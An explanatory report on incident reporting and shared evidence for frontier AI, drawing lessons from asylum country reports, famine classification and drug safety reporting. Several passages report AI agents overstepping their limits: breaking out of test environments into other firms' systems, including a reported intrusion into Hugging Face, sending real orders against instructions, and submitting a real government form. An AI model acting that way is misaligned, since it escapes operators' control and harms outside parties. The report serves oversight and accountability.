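# Shared evidence and regular reporting on frontier AI incidents and risks

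## What is a shared evidence base, and why is one wanted for frontier AI?

A shared evidence base is a body of sourced facts that several decision-makers accept as a starting point. They may still disagree about what to do, but they don't each have to establish what happened, when, and how strong the evidence is. For example, asylum officers and judges use the same reports on conditions in an applicant's country when they decide individual cases.

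Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to send messages, run programs or place orders. In 2026 several agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, as the think tank GovAI recounts in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Regulators, insurers, courts, legislators and the businesses that buy these systems have to make decisions about frontier AI without an agreed account of the facts.

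### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions meant to work across borders. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health (including psychological harm), the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Agreeing on the definitions took over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

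A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, and researchers classify such events differently. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, along with events that did real harm, and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system itself, such as a faulty safeguard, before anything has happened. They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Anyone comparing two published counts of "incidents" therefore has to check first whether both include near misses.

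In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST (national standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), added a term made for AI agents, the "SI control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, where others write frontier AI. It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

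The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent enters another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments may have breached its limits without attacking anyone's computers.

Three invented cases show how far apart the definitions can fall.

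- An appointment agent at a clinic misreads a batch of referrals and books urgent patients as routine. One patient's condition worsens while she waits.
- A developer tests an agent in a simulated warehouse and tells it to deal only with simulated suppliers. The agent e-mails sixty orders to a real packaging firm, whose sales clerk telephones to ask about them before shipping anything.
- A fraudster tricks a company's payment agent into preparing a transfer to his own account. A bank employee stops it.

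| Case | Perset and Aranda | NIST, NSA and CISA | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Incident | Not a control incident: the agent did its own task badly | Incident (harm event) |
| Warehouse | Hazard (near miss) | Control incident | Incident (near miss) |
| Payment | Hazard (near miss) | Not a control incident: an attacker directed the action. Probably a cybersecurity incident | Security incident, outside the scope of their framework |

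The warehouse case is the hardest to classify, because officials would leave it out of a table of incidents if they counted harm but put it near the top if they counted failures of control. Even under the American definition, someone has to judge whether sixty e-mails are "significant", and the agencies say they still have work to do on severity scores.

### Four documents about one event

The warehouse case can also illustrate the differences between a notification, an incident record, a standing report and guidance, which people often confuse.

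A notification is a message telling an authority or an affected party that an incident has occurred. Suppose the agent sent its orders on 3 March, the clerk telephoned on 10 March, and the developer wrote to the packaging firm and a regulator on 12 March. The nine days between the event and the letters are the reporting delay. In the letters, the developer gives the date and number of orders and promises to investigate the cause, because it knows little else yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal message to a designated authority, usually one-way and usually required by law, triggered when an event meets defined criteria. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that deadlines that assume the causes have already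 been analysed will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but this warning is hard to dispute. The Forum also argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary exchanges among companies, researchers and governments. Under that approach, the regulator in this example might never have received a letter.

An incident record is a structured, sourced database entry on one event. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields for such an entry and makes seven compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The warehouse entry would list "hazard" under severity and "economic" under type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version are all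 optional, so an entry can be complete without identifying the model. This keeps the form easy to fill in, but the systems that count as frontier change within months, so the missing details may be the ones a later reader most needs.

A standing report appears on a fixed schedule and follows a known method. It has a stated scope and includes evidence only up to a cut-off date. It covers a period, whereas a record covers one event. For example, researchers working to a cut-off of 30 June might compare the warehouse orders with six other events in which agents under test reached an outside party. They might find that the outsider noticed before the developer did in five of the seven, and add that one developer disputes the account. They would check the sources against each other, say which facts remain uncertain, and publish in September.

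Guidance is advice on what to decide or do. Regulators in two countries could read about the same seven events in the September report, both get the facts right, and still respond differently. One might require developers to warn any outside party within three days, while the other might conclude that existing law is enough. The US agencies' *Key Practices* is voluntary guidance. Its ten practices include limiting what an agent can reach and verifying containment before letting it resume. Perset and colleagues, by contrast, give no advice on preventive or corrective action and leave each country to decide how to respond. It is practical to keep guidance out of a factual report, because readers who dislike the recommendations would have a motive to contest the facts.

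### Where decision-makers get their facts now

Frontier AI has notifications, records and a growing amount of guidance, but the facts are spread across many sources. GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 agent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Regulators also started with different information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while officials in California said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

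*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute RAND, examined incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings to see how insurers were responding to AI. Misinformation was the most common problem in the incidents, while the lawsuits tended to concern intellectual property. An underwriter who read only the incident data would therefore worry about a different risk from one who read only the court records. Some insurers also produce their own evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often underwrite AI policies based on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors. These tests may be good, but courts and regulators do not necessarily see the results.

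Courts depend largely on what the parties present, and buyers depend heavily on the seller and the press. Developers have a similar problem. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, without a shared record "every product team starts from zero". Legislators in the United States have heard this complaint too. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) covers a campaign by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national incident database like those that already exist for aviation and medical devices.

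Existing databases do not yet provide a shared evidence base. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a 2024 review that found the coverage and consistency of five of these databases too limited for good comparison. A decision-maker who consults several of them may still not know whether two entries describe the same kind of event. Wei and Heim add that the independent databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn how to prevent similar incidents.

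### Hoefer's argument for a common record

In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an opinion article from November 2026, Joseph Hoefer argues that policymakers need a shared way of describing how advanced systems go wrong before they can decide what to do about it. He sees the start of one in the US agencies' definitions and applies them to a real event. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. This event fits the new category of control incident well but the older category of cybersecurity incident badly, because nobody had hacked the model and it was not a conventional intrusion.

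Hoefer next argues for collecting many events, because a single strange one is easy to dismiss as an edge case. A collection can show which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which kinds of behaviour look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. Near misses belong in it alongside accidents because they can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. Hoefer says the collection would give people who test models actual behaviour to test for, standards bodies some evidence about which precautions work, and insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. Courts and policymakers could use it to tell a foreseeable failure from a new one.

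The argument for the value of the information is persuasive, but the account of how it would reach all these people is less developed. The channels Hoefer describes run from developers to three federal agencies. An insurer or a judge can't use a report that stays in an agency's files, and the agencies' practice on sharing information publicly is voluntary, like the other nine practices. Someone would still have to collect the records, reconcile them and publish the result, which is the purpose of a standing report.

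Hoefer himself raises a harder problem, which is that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim found the same conflict when they studied nine safety-critical industries. Reporting systems that try both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account are rare, according to their study, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know. This would also limit a common report, which could only be as candid as the material its authors received.

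### Three possible benefits and one large doubt

A common report could make authorities' decisions more consistent. Two authorities that read the same account of an event should at least not reach different results because one lacked facts the other had. They could still reach different results because their rules differ. In the Hugging Face case, California and the EU had different reporting rules, and a shared account of the breach would not have changed them.

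A shared evidence base could also reduce duplicated research. One team could trace an event to its sources and check the dates, and a hundred readers could use the result. This saves effort only if those readers trust the team's work enough not to repeat it.

Hoefer stresses that a shared evidence base would help people recognize patterns earlier, and pooling reports has added information in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, in which reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the regulator's database and added detail on another 7% that other people had already reported. However, patterns are easy to misread. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) observes that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may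 have doubled. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much people use a system, in users, tasks or hours of agent activity, and nobody has such a measure for most uses of AI.

The main doubt is that the evidence will go out of date. In the invented case, the report came out in September but covered evidence only up to 30 June. If the developer had replaced the warehouse agent in August, a buyer reading the report in October would learn about a product no longer on sale, and might wrongly assume that its successor behaved the same way. Real documents have the same problem. In a careful survey, Wei and Heim named China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, and described California's rules as a proposal. Fourteen months later, GovAI was criticising California's reporting threshold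 as too high to catch the Hugging Face breach. The survey's list of laws is now out of date, though its distinction between hazards, near misses and harm events is as useful as ever. A list of what particular models can do might well go out of date even faster than a list of laws.

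## How do country reports serve asylum decisions?

An asylum decision depends partly on what happened to the applicant and whether the officer believes her account. It also depends on conditions in her country, such as whether the police arrest people like her, whether a court would protect her, and whether she could live safely in another city. The officer can ask her about her own life, but he can't research a country from scratch for each claim, especially if his applicants come from a dozen countries. Country of origin information (COI), meaning researched facts about conditions in a country, lets many officers and judges share the results of one investigation.

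Asylum officers need this research because the legal tests require them to predict what would happen to a person in a place that most of them have never visited. Under EU law, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People who don't meet that definition can still receive "subsidiary protection" if they would face a real risk of serious harm on return. Serious harm means execution, torture or inhuman treatment, or a threat to their life from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict.

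Judges use country reports as sources when they decide asylum cases. In *W293 2339966-1/12E* (May 2026, on gesetzefinden.at), an Austrian court found that a Syrian man could return to his home town. Its sources on Syria included the Austrian authorities' own country report, two reports by the Danish Immigration Service, and two documents from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). The EUAA publishes its working method, so outsiders can see how it produces its reports.

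### How the EUAA makes a report

The EUAA's *Country of Origin Information (COI) Report Methodology* (2023) sets the rules that everyone who writes a COI report for the agency must follow. The agency first chooses a country, using figures on how many people apply for asylum and how authorities decide their claims. It then asks national specialists and EU institutions what they need to know.

The researchers next write terms of reference, a list of the topics and questions the report should cover. If applicants say insurgents tried to recruit them, one question might be how the insurgents find their fighters. The questions come from refugee law and from the claims officers receive, which keeps the report from becoming a general survey of the country. The agency prints the list in an annex, and the researchers have to explain in the introduction why they left out any topic on it. Readers can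 then tell whether information is missing because nobody asked for it or because the researchers couldn't find it.

For every source, researchers ask who is providing the information, what it contains, why the source is providing it, and how and when it was gathered. They don't rank types of source in advance, because an organisation that is unreliable on one subject may be valuable on another. The EUAA gives the example of an insurgent group that correctly reports that a battle took place but exaggerates the government's losses and plays down its own. A researcher could use the group's statements as evidence of the battle while warning readers about the casualty figures.

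Researchers should get as close to the event as they can. An eyewitness is a primary source. If a national research unit interviews her and publishes what she said, its report is the original source, because it documents the event for the first time. Another unit's report that quotes it is a secondary source. The distinction matters when researchers check whether sources agree. Suppose a human rights group publishes a claim in 2004, a government repeats it in 2005, and a newspaper quotes the government in 2006. A researcher who cites only the newspaper makes a two-year-old claim look new, which the EUAA calls "round tripping". A researcher who cites all three as agreeing commits "false corroboration", because the government and the newspaper both rely on the 2004 report. Anyone compiling a report on frontier AI would face the same risk whenever several news outlets rewrote one company's announcement.

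Corroboration takes time, so researchers concentrate it where a mistake would do the most damage. If an applicant says she fled an attack on her village, the attack is central to her claim and needs checking against independent sources, but researchers need not verify every entry in a long list of attacks that illustrates a trend. When they find only one source for an important fact, they have to say so and consider why, because a single source means something different in a country with censorship than in one with a free press and many reporters. When they find nothing, they name the main sources they searched and leave open whether the event happened.

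The authors may draw limited conclusions of their own. In one EUAA example, several sources agree that a conflict caused about 100 civilian casualties in 2014, 300 in 2015, 500 in 2016 and 800 in 2017. The authors may conclude that the toll rose steadily, even though no source described the trend, but they may not conclude that civilians from the country qualify for protection or use legal terms that imply it. The report also carries a printed disclaimer that it does not settle the merit of any particular application. A frontier AI report could adopt the same limit. Its authors could write that agents under test contacted outsiders more often than in the previous period, and leave a court to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

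COI researchers from the agency and from national authorities then review the draft. They look for gaps, slanted language and policy advice, and they check random samples of footnotes to see whether the text matches the source. The authors decide which comments to accept, but they must answer every comment they reject. This prevents a national authority from blocking an awkward finding, but it also lets an author overrule a reviewer who is right, subject to the agency's final review.

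The EUAA's July 2026 report on security in Syria, *Syria* (2026), followed these steps. It covers October 2025 to May 2026. The agency and the Austrian research centre ACCORD wrote it, gathering information until 29 May and adding a little more until 19 June in response to reviewers. French, German and Swedish specialists reviewed it. The bibliography takes up nearly 70 of the roughly 230 pages. It is tedious to read, but it lets a lawyer challenge a single sentence by going back to its source.

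The EUAA also discloses the weaknesses of its data. It takes its counts of violent incidents from ACLED, a project that records conflict events around the world, mostly from media and other secondary reports, so unreported violence is missing. ACLED counts deaths but not injuries. It assigns an event to the provincial capital when the exact location is unknown, which can make capitals look more violent than they are. For civilian deaths, the EUAA relies mainly on the Syrian Network for Human Rights, whose volunteers check victims' identities with relatives, witnesses and hospitals. The EUAA adds other organisations' figures where these exist.

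### Turning the facts into an assessment of risk

An officer may learn from a COI report that armed men killed twenty people in a province last year, but she still has to decide whether this makes the province too dangerous for the applicant. The EUAA addresses such questions separately, in its country guidance. *Country Guidance* (2026) describes this guidance as "the joint assessment of the facts under the applicable law."

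The guidance also has different authors. According to the EUAA's *Country Guidance Methodology* (2024), a team of national asylum experts drafts it, and a network of senior policy officials from the participating countries discusses the draft and agrees on it. If the officials can't reach consensus, they may vote. Each country has one vote, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those taking part. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, may comment but has no vote. The EUAA records dissenting opinions, and its management board endorses the final text.

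Guidance on a new country generally takes 9 to 12 months from the first survey of national practice to publication, including COI research. Since the facts can change in that time, the researchers produce an extra update before the drafting team's last meeting so that the officials don't vote on outdated information.

For refugee status, the EUAA assesses "profiles", such as journalists or members of a religious minority. For each profile, it asks whether the acts these people suffer are serious enough to count as persecution, how likely they are to suffer them, and whether the persecutors act for one of the reasons in the legal definition. On likelihood, it generally uses one of three conclusions: a well-founded fear would in general not exist, would depend on the applicant's circumstances, or would in general exist. Even when the conclusion is that it would in general exist, officers have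 to examine the individual case, because a journalist who wrote about football may have less to fear than one who investigated the secret police.

Subsidiary protection because of armed conflict needs a different kind of judgment, since the violence may have nothing to do with who the applicant is. In a few extremely violent places, being there is enough to qualify. Elsewhere the EUAA applies a "sliding scale", so the more violent the area is, the less an applicant needs to show about her personal circumstances. A bus driver who must cross a front line every day might qualify in a province where most office workers would not.

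The guidance on Syria from December 2025 gives the figures behind these judgments. The table covers five governorates, the largest administrative units in Syria, from December 2024 to September 2025. EUAA (2025) placed all five in the category where indiscriminate violence was taking place, but not at a high level.

| Governorate | Security incidents | Incidents per week | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100,000 inhabitants |
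|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 1,235 | 29.4 | 465 | 9 |
| Deir ez-Zor | 970 | 23.1 | 132 | 9 |
| Hasaka | 563 | 13.4 | 12 | 1 |
| Dar'a | 369 | 8.8 | 168 | 13 |
| Hama | 348 | 8.3 | 423 | 25 |

Aleppo had the most incidents and Hama the fewest, yet civilians in Hama died at almost three times the rate of those in Aleppo. Population figures show this difference, as measures of exposure would for AI incidents. The population figures are imperfect because the EUAA used those from March 2025 for the whole period, during which hundreds of thousands of people moved back to Aleppo.

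Hama is in the same category as Hasaka partly because most of Hama's deaths occurred in an outbreak of violence in March 2025 and the numbers fell afterwards. The EUAA's *Indiscriminate violence* (2026) explains that the assessment cannot depend only on a minimum number of casualties, and warns that underreporting leaves the evidence incomplete. This seems reasonable, but it leaves a good deal to judgment, so a reader who checks the numbers still cannot calculate which category a governorate should be in.

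Member states must take the guidance into account but remain free to decide individual cases. The agency warns readers not to cite the guidance as a source of facts, and repeats this warning in its discussion of each governorate. However, the Austrian court listed the December 2025 guidance on Syria among the sources for its findings about the country. One decision can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that busy readers will take facts from whichever document is convenient, even when the publisher has separated facts from assessment.

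The guidance has no fixed expiry date. The EUAA says officers should treat it as valid for as long as events remain consistent with the trends in the evidence behind it. EU law also requires the agency to review guidance if the situation in the country changes, or if there are objective signs that member states aren't using it. Publishers of other regular reports could usefully copy the second requirement, since officials who stop using a document rarely tell its publisher.

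### British country notes and binding cases

In the United Kingdom, the Home Office puts the facts and the assessment into one document, a Country Policy and Information Note. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026) explains how its staff produce the notes. They use much the same research method as the EUAA, including terms of reference, a cut-off date, and warnings about sources that cite one another. Staff may use AI to prepare a note if a human editor reviews the result.

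The team that writes the notes and the caseworkers who decide the claims both work for the Home Office, so outside review is especially important. The Home Office arranges internal and external review before publication, and the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information regularly reviews a sample of published notes. The group can identify bad sourcing or a one-sided summary, but by then caseworkers may already have used the note to refuse claims.

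A note's assessment usually begins with the words "in general". For example, the Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) on religious minorities in Syria concludes that, in general, Christians there are unlikely to face a real risk of persecution or serious harm. It cites reports of attacks and discrimination but finds that these are not frequent or severe enough to put Christians at risk as a group. A Christian applicant can still succeed, but she has to show why her case is different.

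The Home Office warns against inferring how likely an incident is from the number of incidents in news reports, because journalists and human rights organisations concentrate on abuses. Five arrests at a protest suggest a high risk of arrest if ten people attended, but a very low one if 500,000 did. Reports of violence against a large group may also concern only a small part of it, or a few towns. This reasoning is sound, but it can too easily be used against applicants, because in many countries nobody knows how many people attended a protest or how many arrests went unreported.

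British judges also use "country guidance" cases, which the Upper Tribunal designates from among its decisions on immigration appeals. In these cases the judges examine the evidence about a country and make a finding on a general question, such as whether people who left illegally are at risk if they return. Later judges and officials must follow the finding in appeals that raise the same question and depend on the same or similar evidence. The parties therefore don't have to argue about the same country from scratch in every appeal, and the result is less likely to depend on which judge hears the case.

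The Home Office lists three grounds for not following a country guidance case: a later country guidance case has expressly replaced it, it conflicts with another authority that binds the tribunal, or there are "very strong grounds supported by cogent evidence" for departing from it. Disputes about changing conditions fall under the last ground, which is hard to meet. If the tribunal had found in 2023 that a government was torturing its opponents, a six-week ceasefire would hardly be enough to justify departing from that finding. The argument would be much stronger if a new government had been in office for eighteen months and several independent observers had visited the prisons and interviewed former prisoners.

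The Home Office may depart from a country guidance case before the judges do. Its country note can do so when its researchers find a "significant and durable" change, as long as the note explains why. Caseworkers must then apply the note's assessment to the facts of each claim, but judges decide for themselves whether the evidence meets the test. A judge could therefore rely on the old case to allow an appeal against a caseworker's refusal based on the new note, even though both had followed the rules.

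The British system gives a shared finding more force than the EU's duty to take guidance into account, so it should produce more consistent appeal decisions. But an outdated finding can stand until somebody assembles enough evidence to displace it. Applicants whose country has become more dangerous will struggle to do this without good lawyers. Frontier AI systems change within months, so the weaker EU duty looks safer to copy.

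### Where country information goes wrong

A well-known case involving Eritrea shows how several faults can combine. In November 2014 the Danish Immigration Service published a report suggesting that Eritreans who had fled their country's open-ended national service could go home with less danger than most observers believed. Most of its sources were anonymous. Gaim Kibreab, an academic interviewed for the report, said the researchers had quoted him selectively and dissociated himself from it. The British Home Office nevertheless relied on the report in new guidance the following year. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal found in a country guidance case, MST, that people of draft age who had left illegally were still generally at risk.

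That sequence can make a weak report look stronger because another government has adopted it. An official who saw the Danish report and the British guidance might have thought they corroborated each other, when the British had relied on the Danes. Peer review by other governments' researchers might not catch the problem if those governments also want to grant fewer claims.

Selective quotation can also happen later, when an officer writes a refusal letter. EUAA reviewers compare footnotes with sources, and the Home Office links each assessment to the relevant passages of COI, but these checks apply to the published document. An officer who quotes only the reassuring sentence from a balanced page may not be challenged until the applicant appeals, and then only if someone on the applicant's side has read the whole page.

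Facts also go out of date between editions. The Home Office usually updates a note about every two years, and prefers evidence no more than two years old when it drafts one. By the end of that cycle, a caseworker could be relying on an event from almost four years earlier, although staff update a note sooner if a country changes significantly. Large changes can happen mid-cycle, as when Syria's government fell in December 2024. Syrians' monthly asylum applications in Europe dropped from 16,000 in October 2024 to 3,500 in September 2025, according to Euronews (2025), but Syrians still had more claims awaiting a first decision than any other nationality. Officers had to decide claims from people who had fled the old government by working out what the new one would do. This doesn't show how quickly a report on frontier AI would go out of date, but asylum authorities already struggle to keep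 up with a subject that changes more slowly.

Thin sourcing is the hardest of these problems to fix, because careful research can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Even if a researcher correctly identifies the only source, describes its bias and warns the reader, the officer still has to decide the case. The problem would be worse for frontier AI in one respect, because the developer of an AI system may hold nearly all the records of what the system did, while country researchers can often compare a government's account with those of journalists, refugees and the UN.

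### The State Department's reports of 2025

The US State Department publishes annual reports on human rights in other countries. Congress requires them mainly to inform decisions about foreign aid, but American immigration judges have long used them as evidence in asylum cases, and researchers elsewhere cite them too. In August 2025 the department published its reports on 2024, the first under the second Trump administration. They were much shorter than the previous year's and omitted several subjects they had usually covered.

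Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that documents abuses, criticised the omission of several sections, including those on women, LGBT people and government corruption. It also accused the administration of softening its account of friendly governments such as El Salvador, which had agreed to imprison people deported from the United States. The department had listed credible accounts of unlawful killings, torture and life-threatening prison conditions there in its report on 2023, but stated in its report on 2024 that there were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses. The department responded to criticism of the new format by saying it had removed repetition, made the reports easier to read, and brought them closer to what the law requires.

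That reply is a fair defence of shorter reports, and may explain some of the missing sections. It doesn't explain the change on El Salvador, because the department replaced one finding with its opposite. Prison conditions can improve within a year, but a reader would expect to see evidence of so large an improvement.

The missing sections can also mislead asylum officers. A woman fleeing domestic violence might once have used the State Department's report to show that the police in her country ignored such crimes. If the new edition has no section on the subject, an officer may conclude that the problem has eased. The EUAA warns against this inference in its disclaimer. If the State Department printed its terms of reference, as the EUAA does, readers could see that the question had been dropped. Using several independent sources also limits the damage when one of them changes. A later section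 discusses how to protect the people who write an AI report from similar pressure.

### The same claim with and without a current report

An invented case shows what a current report adds. Lena organised a dockworkers' strike in a port town. Her country's government, which used to arrest union organisers, fell in March 2025. In August, armed men from a local militia came to her flat while she was out, and she left the country. An officer in Europe interviewed her in November.

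In the version without a current report, the latest report has a cut-off date of 31 January 2025. It describes in detail how the old government's police arrested organisers, but doesn't mention the militia, whose attacks began only in June. The officer searches the internet for an hour and finds three articles about the new government freeing organisers from prison. He doesn't notice that all three rely on the same ministry statement. He concludes that the danger has passed and refuses Lena's claim.

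His colleague has a similar claim from another organiser in the same town. She trusts the January report and grants protection because of the risk of arrest, although the police no longer arrest anyone. The two applicants get opposite decisions, and neither asylum officer has considered the militia.

Now suppose both officers have a report with a cut-off date of 30 September. The report confirms that the police have stopped arresting organisers. It also describes four killings of organisers in the port since June, which the dockworkers' union and a hospital recorded independently. The union had about 60 organisers in the town, so the militia killed roughly one in fifteen of them within four months. The police made no arrests for the killings. The report looked for evidence that the militia pursues people to the capital and found none, but it adds that hardly any journalists have worked on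 the subject.

Both officers now know that the militia is the danger, and the figure of one in fifteen makes it hard to dismiss the killings as isolated events. Lena's officer still has to decide whether he believes she was an organiser, and whether she could live safely in the capital. The report can't answer the first question and only partly answers the second, so he asks his authority's researchers to look further. They find a former organiser whom the militia traced to the capital in September, and the officer grants Lena protection.

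The report has settled the officers' disagreement about the country, but they may still disagree about individual applicants. The second officer may still refuse her applicant if she doesn't believe that he organised anything.

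## What can be learned from regular reports on famine, medicines, climate and aviation?

Country reports help officials who decide one case at a time. People in other fields have used regular reports to solve different problems, such as deciding when to call a food crisis a famine, how often to recheck a medicine, how to express uncertainty, and how to persuade pilots to admit mistakes. Each has a counterpart in frontier AI.

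### Famine thresholds when evidence is missing

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is an international partnership that includes the UN's food agencies. Its analysts sort areas into five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. Governments and aid agencies use the phases mainly to decide where to send money and food.

An area's phase depends on its worst-off fifth of households. Suppose 8% of households in a district are in Phase 5 and 17% are in Phase 4. Too few are in Phase 5 for a famine, but 25% are in Phase 4 or worse, so the district is in Phase 4. Analysts also check that other evidence fits the phase. In Phase 4, they expect acute malnutrition in 15 to 30% of children and one to two deaths per 10,000 people each day, according to USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022).

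An area is in famine only when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a town of 50,000, that death rate means at least ten deaths a day.

Famines often happen where surveyors can't work, so the IPC has a rule for incomplete evidence. Analysts classify a famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence that the area has crossed all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two and reasonably judge that the area has probably crossed the third (IPC, 2024). FEWS NET, an American early-warning network, points out that both labels mean the same severity. The rule lets analysts classify a famine even when one survey is missing, and the label shows readers that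 the analysts inferred part of the finding.

A Famine Review Committee of independent experts checks these findings. It reviews them when national analysts find a famine or can't agree on whether there is one, when the IPC's central office is concerned, or when a partner organisation asks. The Committee judges whether the classification is plausible and publishes its reasons. It leaves any formal declaration of famine to governments and international agencies, much as country reports leave the decision on an asylum claim to the officer.

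On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate. Its most direct evidence was a July telephone survey in which 36% of households reported very severe hunger. Nobody had been able to survey the population for malnutrition, so the Committee used measurements of children's upper arms from clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. More than 15% of the children were acutely malnourished by this measure, and the share was doubling about every four weeks.

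The evidence on deaths was the weakest. The health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the Gaza Strip. The famine threshold for the strip's 2.1 million people would be about 420 deaths a day, although the Committee applied the threshold only to the governorate. The Committee argued that official counts missed people who died at home, and injured people who died because malnutrition had stopped them healing. From this and the rapid rise in malnutrition, it inferred that deaths in the governorate had passed the threshold.

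The IPC's malnutrition threshold is 30% when surveyors compare children's weight with their height and 15% when they measure arms. Israel's Foreign Ministry accused the IPC of cutting the threshold from 30% to 15% for this report only, according to JURIST's *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025). The accusation doesn't hold up, because the Committee had used arm measurements in every review of Gaza since October 2023, and the famine expert Alex de Waal told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed. But the IPC's own fact sheet mentions only the 30% threshold, so a reader who relied on it could easily have believed the accusation.

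Israel also had a better objection. In a September 2025 reply, COGAT (the Israeli body that oversees aid to Gaza) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the IPC of misusing the arm threshold. Israel National News reported that they put the correct threshold for the Middle East at about 23%. The Committee had relied on earlier surveys from the region, in which comparing weight with height found about 1.9 times as many malnourished children as measuring arms. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the 15% threshold it used. Israel's figure implies a ratio of about 1.3. A survey that measured the same children both ways could have settled the dispute, but there was none from Gaza. The Committee accepted that 15% alone could not separate Phase 4 from Phase 5, and used other evidence to decide. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) itself raised concerns about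 treating arm screenings as rates for the whole population.

The two sides also disagreed about who was to blame for the missing data. De Waal said Israel prevented surveys and then complained about the quality of the evidence. After the October 2025 ceasefire, analysts moved Gaza Governorate down to Phase 4, according to WFP, the UN's World Food Programme. This didn't end the argument. When the IPC published another report in 2026, COGAT said its authors had ignored Israeli data and hadn't contacted Israeli officials, as described in ynet's *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*

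Sometimes there is too little evidence even for the rule on reasonable evidence. The Committee thought conditions in North Gaza were at least as bad as in Gaza Governorate, but it recommended leaving the area unclassified. A reader who looked only at the map might have thought North Gaza was safer. Sudan had a similar problem in October 2026. Surveys in two camps found malnutrition above the famine threshold, but the Committee said it had too little survey data for a full analysis, according to UN News' *Sudan*. Numerical thresholds let people argue about a particular measurement only if someone is able to take it.

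### Medicines: frequent reports while a drug is new

When a drug first goes on sale, its maker may not know about its rarer side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company has tested it on 3,000 people. There is about a 74% chance that none of them had liver failure. Once 100,000 people have taken the drug, doctors should see about ten cases.

EU law therefore requires companies to submit periodic safety update reports, most often while a drug is new. By default, a company reports every six months until the drug goes on sale and for its first two years on the market, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different interval for a particular substance or ask for an immediate report. The company must submit each report within 70 days of its data cut-off date, called the data lock point, or within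 90 days if the report covers more than a year.

Several companies may sell drugs with the same active substance. EU regulators publish a list of common dates so that these companies report at the same time and one assessment can cover all their evidence. Companies must separately notify regulators of a serious suspected side effect within 15 days, so the periodic report can focus on whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks.

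To judge this, the company has to relate the harms to the number of people who took the drug. Suppose it received 12 reports of liver injury in one six-month period and 30 in the next, and sold enough tablets for 4,000 patient-years of treatment in the first period and 15,000 in the second. (One patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each.) Reports more than doubled, but the rate fell from 3 per 1,000 patient-years to 2.

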